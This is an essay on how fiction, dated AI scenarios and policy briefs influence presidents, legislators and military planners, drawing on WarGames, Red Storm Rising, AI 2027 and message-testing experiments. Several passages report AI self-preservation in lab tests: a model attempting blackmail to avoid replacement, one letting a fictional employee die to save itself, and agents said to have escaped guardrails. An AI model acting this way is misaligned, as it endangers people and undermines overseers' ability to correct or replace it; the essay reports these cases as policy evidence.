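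The hearing is good evidence that senators were paying attention to Kokotajlo, but weaker evidence that *AI 2027* influenced them, because he was already known for resigning from OpenAI over safety, and the subcommittee took its subject from the hacking incident. Earlier that month, Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI. In his letter to Altman, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he cited the growing number of experts warning about existential risks and mentioned researchers at Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) also traced the alarm in Congress to insiders at that company.

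The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest example of an incident leading to a bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. According to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill would let officials order companies to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. Lieu said it was needed to deal with a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". That description could also fit the plot of *AI 2027* or *The Terminator*, but Lieu didn't need to cite either because he already had a real case.

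### A thriller recommended after Reykjavik

The record for fiction goes back much further. On October 11 and 12, 1986, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and nearly agreed to give up all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was appalled that they had come so close. She thought that without nuclear weapons, Western Europe would be defenseless against the larger Soviet army.

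Reagan telephoned Thatcher the next day. Her private secretary, Charles Powell, wrote a note of the call, and the British National Archives released it at the end of 2015. According to Powell, Reagan strongly recommended Tom Clancy's new novel *Red Storm Rising*, which he said gave "an excellent picture of the Soviet Union's intentions and strategy". Powell added that the book had clearly impressed the president very much.

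Powell's note is excellent evidence that Reagan paid attention to Clancy's novel, because Powell was an official writing to colleagues at the time and had no reason to promote Clancy's books. It is also decent evidence of what Reagan believed, since he was recommending the novel as a guide to the real Soviet Union.

*Red Storm Rising* also supported Reagan's side of his argument with Thatcher about giving up nuclear weapons. In the novel, NATO fights off a Soviet invasion without using them, and a reader who found that convincing would be less afraid of giving them up. But the novel probably wasn't the source of Reagan's position, because it came out in August 1986 and he had written to Gorbachev about eliminating ballistic missiles in July. At most, it made him more confident in something he already wanted.

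If Thatcher read the book, it didn't persuade her. About a month later she flew to Camp David and got Reagan to agree to a statement that NATO would go on relying on nuclear deterrence. Nothing in this exchange shows that the novel changed either government's agenda or decisions.

Dan Quayle, then a senator from Indiana, used the same novel more directly. He cited *Red Storm Rising* when he argued for money for anti-satellite weapons, which the American side uses to good effect in the book. He was treating an invented battle as evidence that a weapon would work. *Ghost Fleet*'s notes could encourage the same error, though *Red Storm Rising* has no notes. Quayle favored strong defenses anyway, so the novel probably gave him an example to cite rather than changing his mind.

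### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

The best example from fiction is the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager looking for unreleased computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened.

Fred Kaplan, a defense journalist, describes what happened next in *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyberwar. The following Wednesday, Reagan met with his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress at the White House to discuss nuclear missiles. He put down his notes, asked whether anyone had seen the film and retold the plot. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey promised to find out, and a week later he told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think".

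Fifteen months later, on September 17, 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145. It set a national policy for protecting the government's computers and communications, and put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of much of the work.

Unlike most of these stories, Kaplan's account gives a sequence of events and names the person involved at each step. Reagan saw the film, asked a question he had apparently not asked before, assigned a general to look into it, and received an answer. The film therefore put a subject on the president's agenda.

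The link to the signed directive is less certain, because specialists had been working on the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into computers connected to a network. The film's writers had consulted him, and he assured them that their plot was possible. President Carter had issued a directive on protecting government communications in 1977, and the NSA had run a computer security center for the Defense Department since 1981. The government would probably have issued some directive on computers eventually, even without the film. The film plausibly sped this up and made it a presidential matter. The case for the film's influence would be weaker if a draft of the directive turned up from before June 1983, and stronger if a drafting memo mentioned Reagan's question.

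In September 1983, a House subcommittee held a hearing on computer security. That summer, the FBI had caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The subcommittee's chairman, Dan Glickman, showed about four minutes of the film *WarGames*, and one of the Milwaukee hackers testified. The next year, a House committee reporting on a computer crime bill described the film as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other systems. That bill became the first federal law against computer hacking.

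The committee report links a named film to a particular bill, documentary evidence that the account of *Ghost Fleet* and the admiral lacks. But it doesn't show that Congress would have done nothing without the film, because members also had real teenagers to worry about, just as Lieu and Moran later had real AI agents to worry about.

Critics also disliked that the decision gave a spy agency power over civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that moved much of that responsibility to a civilian agency. A film can lead a president to ask whether a danger is real, but the filmmakers don't control who will be told to deal with it.

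### Biden, *Dead Reckoning* and Drezner's objection

On October 30, 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. That day, the Associated Press reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. The villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

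The story spread quickly, usually told as if the film had caused the order. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University who often writes about popular culture, argued that such stories exaggerate. The order had been in preparation for months, and presidents don't produce a document of that length because of a film they recently watched.

The timing supports Drezner. Biden joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, and *Dead Reckoning* opened on July 12. On July 21, when seven companies made voluntary safety commitments, the White House announced that it was developing an executive order. Even if Biden had watched the film on its first weekend, his staff could hardly have started work on the order, negotiated with seven companies and announced their plans in less than a week.

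Even the weaker claim that the film changed the order's contents is doubtful. The best candidate is a clause on models that can evade human control through deception, which fairly describes the Entity. But the commitments of July 21 already had companies testing whether their models could copy themselves, so the government was planning for runaway AI too early for the film to be a likely source.

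Reed's statement was also more careful than the headlines based on it. He said only that the film gave Biden more to worry about, and in the same interview he listed other things that had alarmed the president, including fake images of himself and his dog and software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed and Drezner can both be right, since Reed said the film made an already worried president somewhat more worried, and Drezner denied that this led to the order.

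Reed also had a reason to tell the story, since a Tom Cruise film could attract more press attention to a long technical order than its reporting thresholds for computing power would. The anecdote may be true, but it is weaker evidence than Powell's note, which wasn't written for the press. There is evidence that Biden paid attention to the film, but only a secondhand report that it made him more concerned. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

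### *The Matrix* before a House committee

On the morning of June 25, 2025, members of Congress heard both a fictional scenario and a dated forecast at the same hearing, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing, and the transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, opened by showing a poster of a paralyzed woman who could speak again thanks to AI, a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and news footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. Then he played a clip from *The Matrix* (1999) in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He told his colleagues that the army was a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention.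 He said that China was trying to dominate this technology and that "the nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress".

About a minute later, he said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. It would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He did not want American or Chinese AI released until it was known to be safe.

Reagan asked his question after seeing *WarGames*, but Krishnamoorthi already had a bill in progress when he chose a film clip that helped him explain it. The clip is therefore evidence of how a legislator tries to influence others, but very weak evidence of what influenced him.

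*The Matrix* doesn't seem to have influenced the others much either. Nobody mentioned it again in the remaining hour and a half. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, returned to a different part of Krishnamoorthi's opening, a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the dated forecast. He testified that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He mentioned the date again when answering members' questions, and the members used it too.

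- Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Clark replied that extremely powerful systems were about 18 months away, so Congress needed to pass a federal framework.
- Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised the same proposal. Clark said that time was so short that states should keep the power to act if Congress didn't. Moulton hoped this would affect his colleagues' votes that week.
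- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked when the government needed to have standard safety tests ready. Clark said ideally within a year, because powerful AI would arrive soon after that.

Legislators can turn a date into a deadline, which they couldn't do with *The Matrix*. But none of the members asked Clark how he had arrived at his date. They accepted it on the authority of a man whose company builds the technology and could gain or lose a great deal from the policies under discussion. Nobody mentioned *AI 2027*, although it had been out for almost three months and had a supplement that gave many reasons for a similar date. Another witness, the defense analyst Thomas Mahnken, said that nobody could predict how AI would develop, and the members didn't ask him and Clark to settle the disagreement.

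A set of laboratory experiments worried the members most. Clark described a test in which Anthropic's own model had tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him. After Clark answered, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt much better. Krishnamoorthi used part of his question time to discuss another experiment, in which a model let a fictional employee die to save itself. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, guessed that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

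These experiments are unusual evidence because they are partly fictional. Researchers invented the company, the executive and his affair, then recorded what a real model did. A member of Congress can fear the result without accepting a filmmaker's plot or a forecaster's predicted date.

Moran, who later co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, asked about AI that does its own research. Beall said the danger starts there, and Moran agreed that it was a critical red line. That capability is the central mechanism of *AI 2027*, though nobody mentioned the scenario. Moran could have learned about it from the scenario, a briefing or the companies, which discuss it openly.

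Observers thought the hearing was a turning point and were struck that legislators discussed AGI as something real. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The AI policy newsletter Transformer headlined its article *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Less than a week later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban on state AI laws, but child-safety groups, state governors and many others had opposed the ban, so little of the credit belongs to the hearing.

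China came up throughout the discussion, as it had in Vance's answer. In his written testimony (Beall, 2025), Beall argued that America was in two races, the familiar commercial and military one with China and another toward superintelligence, which he described to the committee as "humanity against time". He suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing about limits on superintelligence, provided that each side could verify what the other was doing. This partly answers Vance's question, since a pause that both countries can verify is less likely to leave one of them behind.

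### Fiction as synthetic experience

Presidents have to make decisions about events that nobody has lived through, such as a war between nuclear powers. The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave think that fiction can substitute for the missing experience. Their paper *Synthetic Experiences* (2017) is named for the impressions, ideas and false memories of the world that people get from stories, and its main example is Tom Clancy.

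Daniel and Musgrave think that a reader absorbed in a story has little attention left for arguing with it. In their account, the story leaves vivid images of how a crisis goes, what each side wants and which weapons work. The reader may later forget that these images came from a novel, and can draw on them in a real decision as if they were memories of real events. The images can form a new belief, strengthen an old one or displace something the reader learned from a better source. Daniel and Musgrave think this happens to leaders as well as to the public.

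Reagan is their most promising subject. He once told Medal of Honor recipients about a bomber pilot who stayed in his falling plane to comfort a wounded gunner and received the medal after his death. Reporters found no such award but did find a similar scene in a 1944 war film. If he could mistake a film for history, he could presumably also absorb ideas about Soviet strategy from Clancy.

The theory only partly fits *WarGames*. Reagan knew little about computers, so he had few facts to set against the plot, and the film made a strong impression on him. But he knew it was fiction, and he asked a general whether it was realistic. People who knew the subject then answered his question. This was a much safer use of a story than Quayle's argument for the weapon, which he based directly on the novel.

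The main weakness of the idea that fiction forms or strengthens leaders' beliefs is that it is hard to refute, because a novel can be said to have formed a belief if a leader changes his mind after reading it, and may have strengthened one if he doesn't. A proper test needs a prediction made in advance. For example, fiction should affect leaders more on subjects where they have less experience. Researchers could test this by showing the same film to officials who have worked on its subject and officials who haven't.

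Daniel and Musgrave wrote about fiction, but the mechanism they describe should apply to *AI 2027* too. Douthat said he read it quickly and had about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts about the future" before he turned to his work and children and set it aside. A table of probabilities would probably not have had that effect. The footnotes in *AI 2027* may do nothing to prevent an official from having a synthetic experience, and may make the images harder to discount later.

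Officials still treat dated scenarios and fiction differently in public. In July 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders warned that people might lose control of AI and said, "This is not science fiction." He attributed the fear to very knowledgeable people, including one he had just spoken to. Vance called *AI 2027* a "paper". Politicians who want others to take a danger seriously evidently prefer to credit an expert, even if a film introduced the idea to the public first.

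### The form or the leader

The table sets the furthest stage that the evidence reaches beside what the government was already doing.

| Work and official | Furthest stage with good evidence | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, Vance | Attention | A race with China |
| *Red Storm Rising*, Reagan | Attention, with signs of belief | His proposal to scrap ballistic missiles |
| *WarGames*, Reagan | Agenda, and perhaps a decision | Years of work by specialists |
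| *Dead Reckoning*, Biden | Attention, with signs of belief | The executive order |
| *The Matrix*, Krishnamoorthi's colleagues | Attention | His AGI bill |

Only a film got as far as the agenda, but judging fiction against *AI 2027* on that basis is unfair to the scenario in several ways. Three of the four works of fiction reached a president, who can order a general to investigate, while *AI 2027* reached a vice president, who can't sign a directive. Reagan's directive took 15 months, and Vance spoke only seven weeks after *AI 2027* was published. Fiction has also had decades to produce a success, while detailed, dated AI scenarios are only a few years old.

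We also hear mostly about the works that influenced policy, and rarely about those that a president watched or read and did nothing about. The Reagans watched several hundred films during his presidency, and people still talk about a handful of them. If *WarGames* was the only one that led to a directive, then films can have this effect but hardly ever do. A fair estimate of how often dated scenarios influence policy would have to include the ones that officials never read.

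Reagan's personality explains only part of how he responded. He was a former actor who thought in stories, and probably few other presidents would have interrupted a meeting about missiles to retell a film. But *WarGames* led him to ask a new question, while *Red Storm Rising* and *The Day After* mainly supported policies he already had. He responded differently to the two films within a few months, so something about the films or the circumstances must also have mattered.

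The most likely explanation is the kind of question each story raised. Reagan could ask whether a teenager could break into a military computer, and Vessey could find out within a week. Nobody had built a policy or a campaign around the answer, and specialists already had proposals. *The Day After* raised the question of whether America should keep building nuclear weapons, on which Reagan had held firm views for years. *AI 2027* left Vance asking whether China would pause. Nobody could answer that quickly, and he fell back on the view of China that most of Washington already shared. Krishnamoorthi, who used a film, arrived at the same view.

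This explanation is based on very few cases, which were chosen because they were memorable, so it could easily be wrong. If it is right, a dated scenario should have more effect on an official when it contains a factual claim that a subordinate can check quickly, such as that foreign spies could steal a leading company's model today. If Vance had asked an intelligence agency about that after reading *AI 2027*, the agency could have answered without judging whether superintelligence would arrive in 2027.

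## What staff, analysts and military planners use

Analysts and aides would have handled such a question for Vance, and they also sort much of what presidents and legislators read. Researchers have tested whether stories or statistics work better on legislators, aides and agency officials, who number in the thousands, whereas there are too few presidents for an experiment.

### Stories and statistics in short briefs

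In 2009 Ross Brownson, a public health researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, and his colleagues sent a short brief on breast cancer screening to policymakers in six American states, and they published the results in 2011. Each policymaker received one of four versions at random. Two versions featured personal stories about mammograms, and the other two featured percentages. One version of each kind used statewide figures, and the other used local figures. All four gave the same background statistics and recommendations, so even the story versions contained plenty of data.

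The 291 people who took part, 35% of those invited, rated their brief on a scale from 1 to 5. They found all the versions clear and credible, but disagreed about whether they would use them. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018), in *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, give the average likelihood of use for the briefs with state figures:

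- Legislative staff, such as people who work for committees, gave the story-focused brief 3.4 and the data-focused brief 2.5.
- Legislators gave the story-focused brief 3.1 and the data-focused brief 4.1.
- Executive officials, such as division directors and program heads, showed no statistically significant preference.

Across all participants, stories and data scored almost the same because the preferences of staff and legislators roughly canceled out. That average obscures a practical problem for advocates, since the aide who opens their mail may want a story while the legislator the aide works for may want data.

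The experiment was small, though, with about 24 people for each combination of group and brief. Brownson's team measured four outcomes in three groups, which makes 12 comparisons. If the briefs made no difference and the comparisons were independent, two or more would still look statistically significant about 12% of the time. Petkovic and colleagues rated the risk of bias from missing answers as high because most of the people invited never replied. The experiment also didn't test the reasons for the split. One possible explanation is that an aide may need an anecdote for a speech, while a legislator already hears them from constituents all week.

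Later experiments give advocates little reason to rely on stories to persuade legislators. For *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021), Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues recruited 623 state legislators in late 2019. Some read a story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. Others read the same arguments for public spending on childcare without the couple, a combination of the two, or nothing.

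None of the messages raised support for the spending. The legislators also rated how likely they were to help get the policies onto the agenda by discussing them with colleagues, introducing them for debate or asking a staffer for a brief. Those who had read the story scored 0.36 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who had read nothing. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the story did not do significantly worse than the plain message, so it is safer to conclude that the story failed to help than that it did harm.

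The same story did work on the general public, whatever their party. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators have to weigh a proposal against the budget and their deals with other members. Legislators also tell stories to get their own bills passed, so they may be more skeptical of other people's. The story weakened Republicans' belief in the benefits of childcare more than Democrats', but party made no significant difference to its effect on support or on plans to act. *What research tells us about effective advocacy might surprise you* (2022), a summary from the study's funder, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that the stories seemed to deepen political divides.

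Adding statistics to a story can sometimes reduce the objections it provokes. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015), in *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, showed 496 state legislators a story about "food deserts", poor areas without a supermarket nearby. Legislators argued with the story more when it was about one person and had no statistics. "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem," one wrote. Adding a map of how common food deserts are nationwide offset this effect, but the map made no difference when the story was about a whole community.

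The map of food deserts answered the objection that Jason was a special case. Readers can raise the same objection to a novel about one war or one runaway AI, but a novelist has no comparable evidence to answer it. The nearest equivalent in a dated scenario is a measured trend, such as METR's time horizon.

Officials' stated preferences are a poor guide to what gets their attention. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 331 local officials one of four briefs on zoning and obesity. One told stories, one explained risks with simple numbers and pictures, one did both, and one was a conventional brief. No version did significantly better than the others, and overall 42% of the officials said they would probably use what they had read. Of the officials, 92% said that data on their own area were important in deciding what to work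 on. But *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* reports a trial in which researchers emailed state legislators about child abuse, and local data had no such clear effect. Adding figures for the legislator's own state or for the cost to the state made no significant overall difference to how many opened the brief or asked for a consultation.

In an experiment on briefs about farming programs in poor countries, Petkovic and colleagues report that the brief did little to change the views of readers who already had an opinion on the evidence, but many readers who had none formed one after reading it. State legislatures have long dealt with childcare and obesity, whereas in 2025 many officials had no settled view on superintelligence. A dated scenario may therefore have had a better chance of influencing them than the childcare story had with legislators.

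All of these experiments used short texts about familiar problems, mostly in health. The legislators in the childcare study spent an average of two and a half minutes reading. Nobody knows whether their reactions would carry over to the 71-page *AI 2027* or to a novel. Most of the researchers also relied on what participants said they thought or intended to do. The trial on child abuse recorded what legislators did, but only whether they opened the brief or asked for a consultation. According to a survey that Dodson and colleagues cite, policymakers read in detail only 27% of what they receive and never get to 35% of it, so a long scenario will often go unread.

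### The sender

Officials' willingness to read something also depends on who sent it. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomized trials by Elizabeth Long and colleagues at Penn State. In each trial, they sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails with fact sheets on drug and alcohol problems to state and federal policymakers already active on the subject. In the first two trials, more people clicked on the fact sheet when the sender described their own experience of addiction or their reasons for studying it. In later trials, telling somebody else's story often reduced opens, clicks and replies.

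The fifth trial only partly fit this pattern. According to the abstract of *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement* (2024), personal stories brought more replies whoever sent them, although more people opened the email when the sender was telling their own story. Clicks also measure only attention. Still, the trials suggest that Kokotajlo describing why he left OpenAI would get a better reception than a lobbyist forwarding *AI 2027*.

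Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four other randomized trials. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee were the changes that most often got people to open or click on messages. How common the problem was in the legislator's state mostly made no difference.

The best results came from working with officials over time. Max Crowley and colleagues ran an experiment in which researchers collaborated with congressional offices. The Living Library's *Lawmakers’ use of scientific evidence can be improved* quotes their finding that policymakers came to value research more and that their legislation seemed to include more of it. None of the experiments with briefs showed an effect on legislation. But collaboration is much more expensive than an email, and it requires an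 office willing to take part.

In Washington University in St. Louis' *Legislators who prioritize fighting cancer more likely to base decisions on research* (2016), Brownson later advised cancer policy advocates to tell a compelling story through someone the policymaker respects. This is sensible, but the advice is based on a survey of legislators rather than an experiment, and advocates still have to find such a person.

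### Fiction that the armed forces ask for

The American armed forces have gone further than legislatures and now request documented fiction. In *FICINT and Warfighting Assumptions* (Galdorisi, 2023), George Galdorisi, a retired naval aviator who writes military thrillers, says officials used to ignore such stories or call them unhelpful. By 2023 the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, the Naval War College, the Army War College and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center were all sponsoring fiction contests. So were the Atlantic Council and other outside groups. Hundreds of cadets, along with officers from several commands, attended an event on the subject at the Air Force Academy.

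Military organizations also put novels on reading lists. *Ghost Fleet* and *Burn-In* are both on American military lists, according to the national security news site Defense One (2026). A reading list is better evidence than a sales figure because it shows that somebody in authority thought officers should read the book, though it doesn't show how many did.

Some organizations commission their own stories. In 2016 the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory published three science fiction stories to go with its forecast of the world in 2030–2045. The Army Cyber Institute at West Point has worked with Arizona State University to produce graphic novellas about future cyberattacks. Singer and Cole sell such stories through their company, Useful Fiction, which lists all the main American military services, NATO and intelligence agencies among its clients.

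The company's website also lists *Stories from Tomorrow*, a collection that it says the US Army commissioned. But the British defense ministry's science laboratory published a collection with that title in 2023, written with Singer and Cole, so the website may have named the wrong army. The error would be small, but it is a reason to check the company's other claims about its successes.

Organizations order these stories for two purposes, one of which is to explain a plan they already have. Ike Wilson, a retired Army colonel and president of the Joint Special Operations University, attended a three-day workshop with people who had worked on *The Mandalorian* and *Band of Brothers*. *Telling Tales* reports that he left feeling ready to tell the story of modernized special operations forces through fiction. Wilson already had his message, and the workshop helped him convey it. Useful Fiction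 also sells "change management", which means using stories to get an institution's own people to accept change. The *AI 2027* team wants nearly the opposite, which is for outsiders to persuade an institution.

The other purpose is to find weaknesses. Galdorisi told the cadets to imagine planning an attack on the United States and ask how easy it would be to bring in a biological weapon by sea or shut down a city's water. He thought cadets were better placed to do this than Pentagon staff, who are too busy with their daily work. A specialist can look into these questions, like Reagan's about *WarGames*, without first deciding how likely the attack is.

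In February 2026 Defense One launched "Fictional Intelligence", a monthly series of short stories by Singer and Cole. The first was about space, special forces and China's growing presence in Latin America. Singer described the stories as "not predictions, but tools" for thinking. The site's executive editor called the series an ideal "weekend read", so it seems meant for officers' spare time as much as for their planning.

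Enthusiasts sometimes claim more for stories than the evidence supports. Galdorisi quotes a line from Michael Lewis's *The Undoing Project*: "No one ever made a decision based on a number ..." But legislators in Brownson's study said they were more likely to use the numbers. Lewis's book is about Kahneman and Tversky, whose experiments showed how easily a plausible story leads people to misjudge a probability.

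Galdorisi also presents his novel *Fire and Ice*, published in early 2021, as a prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine the following year. In the novel, Putin attacks a neighbor to distract Russians from their economic troubles. That is a respectable guess, but Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014. Galdorisi had also written eight novels by the time he spoke, so a fair assessment of his record would include the other seven.

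### What *Ghost Fleet*'s authors claim

*Ghost Fleet* is the main evidence that documented fiction changes what a military does. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* lists the effects Singer and Cole have publicly claimed for the novel. The table compares each claim with independent evidence.

| Claimed effect | Evidence from other sources | What that evidence shows |
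|---|---|---|
| Three government investigations | No agency or report named in the claim | Nothing yet |
| Changes in military training | The novel's place on reading lists | Attention |
| Testimony to Congress | The record of a 2015 Senate hearing | Attention |
| A $3.6 billion program for unmanned ships | A Pentagon program called Ghost Fleet Overlord | A shared name |

The investigations would be the most impressive effect if somebody could confirm them. Reports on weaknesses in American weapons are often secret, so the lack of a public document is not strong evidence against the claim. But Singer and Cole could say which agencies investigated and in which years, and a journalist could then ask those agencies whether the novel influenced the decision to investigate.

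Changes in training should be easier to confirm, because thousands of people go through a training program and some would remember a new exercise. A reading list is some evidence, but it shows only that someone recommended the novel. Better evidence would be an exercise plan that cites the novel, or an instructor who explains how the course was different before.

In November 2015, a few months after the novel came out, Singer testified at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the future of warfare and used the novel's imagined world war to make his points. He was already a well-known defense expert who had written books on military robots and private armies, so the committee might have invited him without the novel, though perhaps not to talk about a third world war.

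The Pentagon also had a program called Ghost Fleet Overlord, which converted commercial vessels to sail with little or no crew. The shared name is weaker evidence of the novel's influence than it seems, because sailors used "ghost fleet" for laid-up reserve ships long before 2015, and the novel's title has that older meaning. In the story, the Navy brings retired ships back into service, with crews, because the enemy has disabled its modern ones. Robot ships are almost the opposite idea, which makes it harder to argue that the plot inspired the program.

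The word "seducing" in the New Lines headline fairly summarizes critics' worry that a good thriller can bypass an officer's judgment. The choice of stories makes this worse. A thriller needs an attack, and the attack makes a better story if American defenses fail, so nearly every plot gives readers a reason to buy or fix something. Stories in which deterrence holds don't become bestsellers. An officer who has read ten novels about a war with China has read ten versions of the same mistake, underestimating the enemy, but may never have read one in which the United States starts the war because a faulty sensor reported an attack.

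Supporters can reply that a military exists to prepare for bad outcomes. That is a good reason to use fiction to find weaknesses, but not to decide which enemy to prepare for. A command could reduce the problem at little expense by ordering stories about false alarms as well as surprise attacks.

### Letters and diaries in *Global Trends*

American intelligence officials use fiction more cautiously. About every four years, the National Intelligence Council, now part of the ODNI, publishes *Global Trends*, a report on the next 15 to 20 years. The December 2004 edition, which looked ahead to 2020, includes a letter from an invented grandson of Osama bin Laden about a new caliphate, a diary entry by a secretary-general of the United Nations, and text messages between two arms dealers. In the November 2008 edition, a fictional American president writes in his diary in October 2020, after a hurricane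 has flooded Manhattan.

These passages are a few pages in a long report on population, energy, trade and war. The council sets out the trends, then uses the letters and diaries to show what living with them might be like. A reader who finds the president's diary silly can skip it and still have the analysis. Readers of *AI 2027* meet the story first and have to look for the research behind it. A long report gets fewer readers than a thriller, but an analyst can quote it in a briefing without defending an invented character.

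The council also published several of these futures in each edition and said they weren't forecasts, so nobody could call the set wrong, as with the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. Some strikingly resembled later events, such as Hurricane Sandy's flooding of lower Manhattan in 2012 and the Islamic State's declaration of a caliphate in 2014. But the council had described many events, and it gave no probabilities that anyone could have acted on.

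The office that tells analysts to keep assumptions separate from evidence evidently accepts a fictional diary, as long as readers can see where it starts and ends. The council times the report for the start of a presidential term, so new officials may well notice it. Evidence that one of the letters changed an official's decision is much harder to find.

### Acting out *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, officials can take part in a scenario like *AI 2027* instead of reading it. Someone plays the AI systems, and others play the human roles. The players say what they will do over the next few months of the story, and a facilitator works out the results before the group moves to the next period. The ending results from these rounds and is not scripted in advance.

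A player in an exercise has to answer the hard question rather than leave it to the author. An official who thinks China would never agree to a pause has to test this view on the person playing China, who may offer a deal. When Douthat asked Vance about a pause, Vance could say he didn't know and change the subject, but in an exercise he would have had to give an order and then deal with how the other players responded.

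Some experimental evidence suggests that acting out a conflict teaches people things that thinking about it doesn't. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a comparison of ways to predict how six real conflicts had ended.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| People using their own judgment | 28% |
| Game theorists | 37% |
| People playing the roles of the two sides | 64% |

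The role players were mostly students with no special knowledge, so the improvement probably came from having to respond to an opponent. This supports using exercises to study how Washington and Beijing might treat each other. It gives less support for using them to study the AI's moves, because the participants in Green's study played other people, and nobody knows how to play a superintelligence realistically.

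Very senior officials sometimes play in war games. In June 1983, the month Reagan watched *WarGames*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General Vessey took part in a secret game called Proud Prophet. According to Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), they followed existing American plans, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war. Bracken thinks this helped persuade the administration to stop talking about limited nuclear strikes. If he is right, the game changed a belief at the top of the Pentagon. No one has shown that *Ghost Fleet* did that. But Bracken wrote this almost 30 years later, and the administration had other reasons to change its tone, including large protests in Europe.

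An exercise can also mislead people. The facilitator decides how fast AI improves and whether a safety measure works, so a player who loses control of the AI may be learning mostly about the facilitator's opinions. The player may also remember losing control more vividly than anything they could have read. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100% after only imagining several futures, and people who have spent an afternoon acting one out could easily do worse.

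The beliefs of an exercise's players are much easier to study than those of a book's readers. The organizers know who the players are and could ask each one before the game, just after it and six months later to write down the chance of losing control of AI. They could also run the same exercise with fast and slow AI progress to see how much the answers depend on the facilitator. Each group is small, so it would take a few dozen sessions to learn much, but the AI Futures Project has already run that many.

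### Why institutions trust stories they ordered

A military command that pays for a story has already decided that the subject matters. It chooses the question, gives the writer people to interview and can correct technical mistakes before anyone else sees the story. The officer who ordered it also has a personal reason to get colleagues to read it, since an unread story wastes that officer's budget. An advocate who sends in a scenario has none of these advantages and must first find a sympathetic reader.

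Officials also have good reason to be suspicious of advocates. Someone who writes a scenario to get a law passed has an incentive to leave out the futures in which the law is unnecessary. The childcare experiment suggests that legislators may apply this skepticism even to an honest story. Writers working on commission also have incentives, mainly to be hired again. The institution that hires them may be less likely to notice the resulting bias because it favors the institution.

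Trust probably comes partly from the working relationship. Crowley's researchers had their effect by collaborating with congressional offices, and Singer and Cole gave briefings for years before many of their clients hired them. If working relationships do build trust, an unpaid advocate could gain some of a commissioned writer's advantages by asking an agency which questions it can't answer and writing about those.

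Commissioned fiction is limited because institutions rarely order stories they don't want to hear. The Navy can learn from a plot in which China disables its ships, because the remedy is better ships, but a plot in which the ships turn out to be useless would threaten the people paying for it. An American administration that is promoting data centers and a race with China is unlikely to commission a story like *AI 2027*, in which the leading company slows down in the less deadly ending.
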